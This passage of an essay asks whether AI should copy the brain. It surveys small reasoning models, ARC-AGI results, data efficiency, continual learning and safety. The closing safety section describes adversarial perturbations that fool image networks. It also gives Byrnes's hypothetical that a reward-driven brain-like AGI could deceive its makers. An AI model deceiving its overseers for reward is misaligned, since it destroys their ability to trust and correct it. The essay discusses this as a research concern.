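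So working at several speeds, another of HRM's three brain features, does seem to help, although the two separate modules don't. Glass and colleagues explain the benefit without mentioning biology. They think the slow numbers stop the model from memorising the training puzzles, and they cite older engineering work that used the same idea. The brain gave HRM's designers reasonable ideas to try, but only the ablations showed which ones helped.

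### What language models could do by late 2026

None of these small models came close to the best language models, which still use the transformer, as far as outsiders know. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a 97.5% score on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. HRM's run cost $1.48 a puzzle, although that price included training and Gemini's didn't.

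ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% at release, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the new model in the standard set-up. The model scored 99.9% in another set-up, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what it keeps in view.

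Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that ARC Prize said it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and that Marcus disputes that it is. People disagree partly about what counts as the system, since the higher score belongs to a model plus software that helps it remember. Puzzles are also a small sample of intellectual work. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Someone can reasonably say that AGI has arrived, or nearly, if they allow help and test mainly for reasoning, or that it hasn't if they require it to do a whole job unaided.

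### Arguments for a more brain-like design

People who think AI needs more from the brain disagree about what to copy. Cannell would copy its general way of learning. Under his universal learning machine hypothesis, people are born with learning machinery, a rough brain layout and some simple reflexes, and they learn almost everything else. One piece of evidence is a 2000 experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that area developed cells that respond to edges. Another is the size of the genome, which holds about 6 billion bits, or fewer than 0.0001 bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses.

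The hypothesis doesn't easily explain some facts, such as why specialised areas are in similar places in different people's brains and why the rewired ferrets had poorer vision. Even if it is right, it supports brain-like AI less than Cannell supposed. It implies that a fairly simple learning method can produce intelligence when it has enough data and computing power. There may be many such methods, and backpropagation in a transformer could be one.

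Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and contains almost no knowledge at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has built-in circuits that produce hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of company, and these signals train the learning subsystem. For example, a crude built-in detector might react to anything small that scuttles, and the cortex would then learn what spiders are and where to expect them. Byrnes expects language models to stall before AGI, and thinks the people who eventually build AGI may use something closer to the brain's learning subsystem, built around planning and rewards.

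The researcher Adam Marblestone puts more weight on the built-in objectives. With Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he argued in 2016 that the brain trains different areas on different goals and changes those goals as a child develops. They suggest, for example, that a baby might learn to recognise hands by starting with a simple rule that picks out any moving thing that makes another thing move. Most such things are hands, so the rule supplies labelled examples, and knowing about hands then helps the baby learn where people are looking. A network that only predicts the next word has no such sequence of lessons, but developers already train language models in stages, first on text, then on people's ratings, and then on problems with checkable answers. They may be able to invent good objectives without finding out which ones evolution produced.

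Zador and colleagues, including Marblestone and LeCun, want AI researchers to match animal abilities before attempting human ones. An artificial animal, in a robot body or a simulation, would pass their embodied Turing test if its behavior were indistinguishable from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They propose working up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, using data neuroscientists have already collected. They expect the step from an animal's skills to human intelligence to be comparatively small, since abstract thought evolved very recently.

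That order has looked less necessary since 2022, because language models became good at mathematics and programming while robots still handled objects far worse than animals do. Animal skills could still be essential for AGI if its definition includes physical work, and they might help with common sense about the physical world.

LeCun's own proposal, set out in 2022, centres on a world model, a network that predicts how a situation would change if the system took a particular action. The system would plan by trying out actions in this model first. LeCun compares parts of the design to the brain, including a fixed module that registers something like pain or hunger, but he also has engineering reasons for it. For example, it is wasteful to predict the movement of every leaf in a video, so his model predicts a simplified description of the scene. He also argues that a system that writes one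 word at a time will eventually go wrong. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 words is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a language model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each word, its chance of writing 10,000 words without a mistake is about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model can never notice and repair a mistake. Today's models often do both, so the argument is much weaker than it looks.

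### The case that AI needs nothing more from the brain

The Transmitter's essay on the brain and intelligence predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging. Digital computers can easily perform operations that are awkward for neurons, such as a transformer's attention, so AI designed for computers need not be limited to what brain tissue can do. The essay also predicts that AI will contribute more to neuroscience in future than neuroscience will contribute to AI.

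The past decade supports this. When critics named an ability that AI lacked, engineers usually improved it with more training, more computing or a change to the surrounding software, and rarely by consulting neuroscientists. But the same methods may not supply whatever is still missing. The best way to judge is to apply Kokotajlo's test to particular abilities, asking whether powerful AI needs each one and whether engineers will fail to supply it soon by other means.

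### Learning from little data

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, so data efficiency is a popular candidate for something AI must take from the brain. The comparison looks different if it includes the other senses. LeCun estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. Over roughly 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, that makes:

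16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 6 × 10¹³ bytes of text, at four bytes for each word or word fragment. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so a byte of it isn't equivalent to a byte of text, but children still learn from a lot of data.

There is also a difference between the data needed to create a system and the data it needs to learn a new task. AGI can take a lot of data to create, as long as there is enough text, video and simulated practice to train it. But it has to learn new tasks from few examples, because most jobs don't come with a million. Language models have improved greatly at this. A model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle sees only two or three examples of the puzzle's rule, although developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles.

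The small reasoning models are less data-efficient than they appear. Glass and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 Sudokus but made 1,000 altered copies of each, whereas a person can learn the rules from a short paragraph. ARC Prize found that HRM got most of its ability from the worked examples of the puzzles it would later face. Removing all the other training puzzles lowered its score only from 41% to 31%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM gains almost 11 points by answering 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle and choosing the most common answer.

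Even so, these models show how much ordinary engineering can change the amount of data a network needs, without anyone having to discover how children learn. Glass and colleagues trained a rival design, the Recursive Stem Model, on the same 1,000 Sudokus. At their best, the Recursive Stem Model solved about 20% of the test puzzles and the design with many speeds solved 92%. The Recursive Stem Model's creator had reported 97.5% after training it on 3.8 million different puzzles and letting it work for longer on the test.

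Data efficiency therefore probably fails Kokotajlo's test for work done with text and code. The case for needing it is stronger for robots, because a robot can't practise a million times if it drops plates while learning, and simulations don't yet reproduce everything that happens when a hand grips an object.

### Learning after release

Continual learning is a more serious gap. An employee who starts a job in January is usually much better at it by June, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice in that way. The usual remedy is software that saves notes for the model or searches its old conversations.

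In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why notes may not be enough. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written advice to the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No advice would enable that student to play well. In an interview with Patel the same year, Sutton made the related complaint that language models don't learn from the consequences of what they do.

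HRM is even worse in this respect, despite its biological inspiration. When it answers, its input includes a label for the puzzle instead of the worked examples, and it learns which rule goes with which label during training. ARC Prize notes that it can only attempt puzzles whose labels were in its training data. TRM works the same way, and its score drops to zero with a blank or random label. A new set of puzzles requires training the model again, and ARC Prize's run of 100 puzzles took more than nine hours.

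Engineers have several substitutes for the brain's constant learning. They can give a model a longer memory outside its weights, or retrain it regularly on a mixture of new and old material, which reduces forgetting as replay does. On ARC-AGI-3, better tools for managing memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing its weights, which suggests that the first approach can be very effective. But those environments take much less time to learn than a profession, so the result doesn't answer Patel's objection about skills that nobody can write down.

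An AGI that has to do a whole job probably needs some form of continual learning, so continual learning passes the first half of Kokotajlo's test. The second half is still open. If outside memory and regular retraining prove too clumsy, neuroscience would be a sensible place to look for an alternative, since brains already solve the problem. Kumaran and colleagues' theory suggests combining a fast learner with a slow one. But an engineer could build that combination from a language model and a database, using methods very different from those of the hippocampus.

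### Would brain-like AI be safer?

Mineault makes a hopeful case in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, drawing on a longer paper he wrote with colleagues. In one of his examples, an image network correctly labels a photograph of his dog a chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds a faint pattern that people can't see. Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker shifts each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. The weighted sum rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Language models have similar weaknesses, and Mineault says that larger networks and more data haven't removed them. If we knew why people aren't fooled, we might build the same protection into AI.

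Mineault also hopes that studying how people grasp one another's intentions could help AI do what its users mean. He concedes that neuroscientists can't yet explain most of these abilities, and that people aren't always safe. He recommends copying only the useful parts of the brain.

He also hopes that methods from neuroscience will help engineers inspect AI. The work on HRM gives some reason for doubt. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about a puzzle, such as whether a path was valid, from HRM's internal states with roughly 90% accuracy. But when they erased the directions that carried those facts, the model's behaviour changed no more than when they erased random ones. HRM also reasons without writing anything down. A language model's written reasoning can be misleading, but it gives people something to check, which a more brain-like design might not do.

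Byrnes worries about what a brain-like AGI would want. Language models get much of their behaviour from imitating what people have written, which includes ordinary decency as well as cruelty. A system built like Byrnes's learning subsystem would instead learn whatever earns reward. In people, some rewards come from innate social drives that make us care about others, and nobody knows how the circuits behind these drives work. If engineers work out how the cortex learns before anyone understands these drives, they could build a system as capable as a person but with no concern for people. It would have good reason to deceive its makers whenever that brought more reward.

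This danger depends on Byrnes being right that AGI will rely mainly on rewards, and even then developers may find other ways to train it to care about people. But his argument affects which research should come first. Mineault proposes large projects to map and record brains in general, whereas Byrnes would prioritize the small, old structures that produce social feelings. A better understanding of the cortex could make AI more capable without making it safer.
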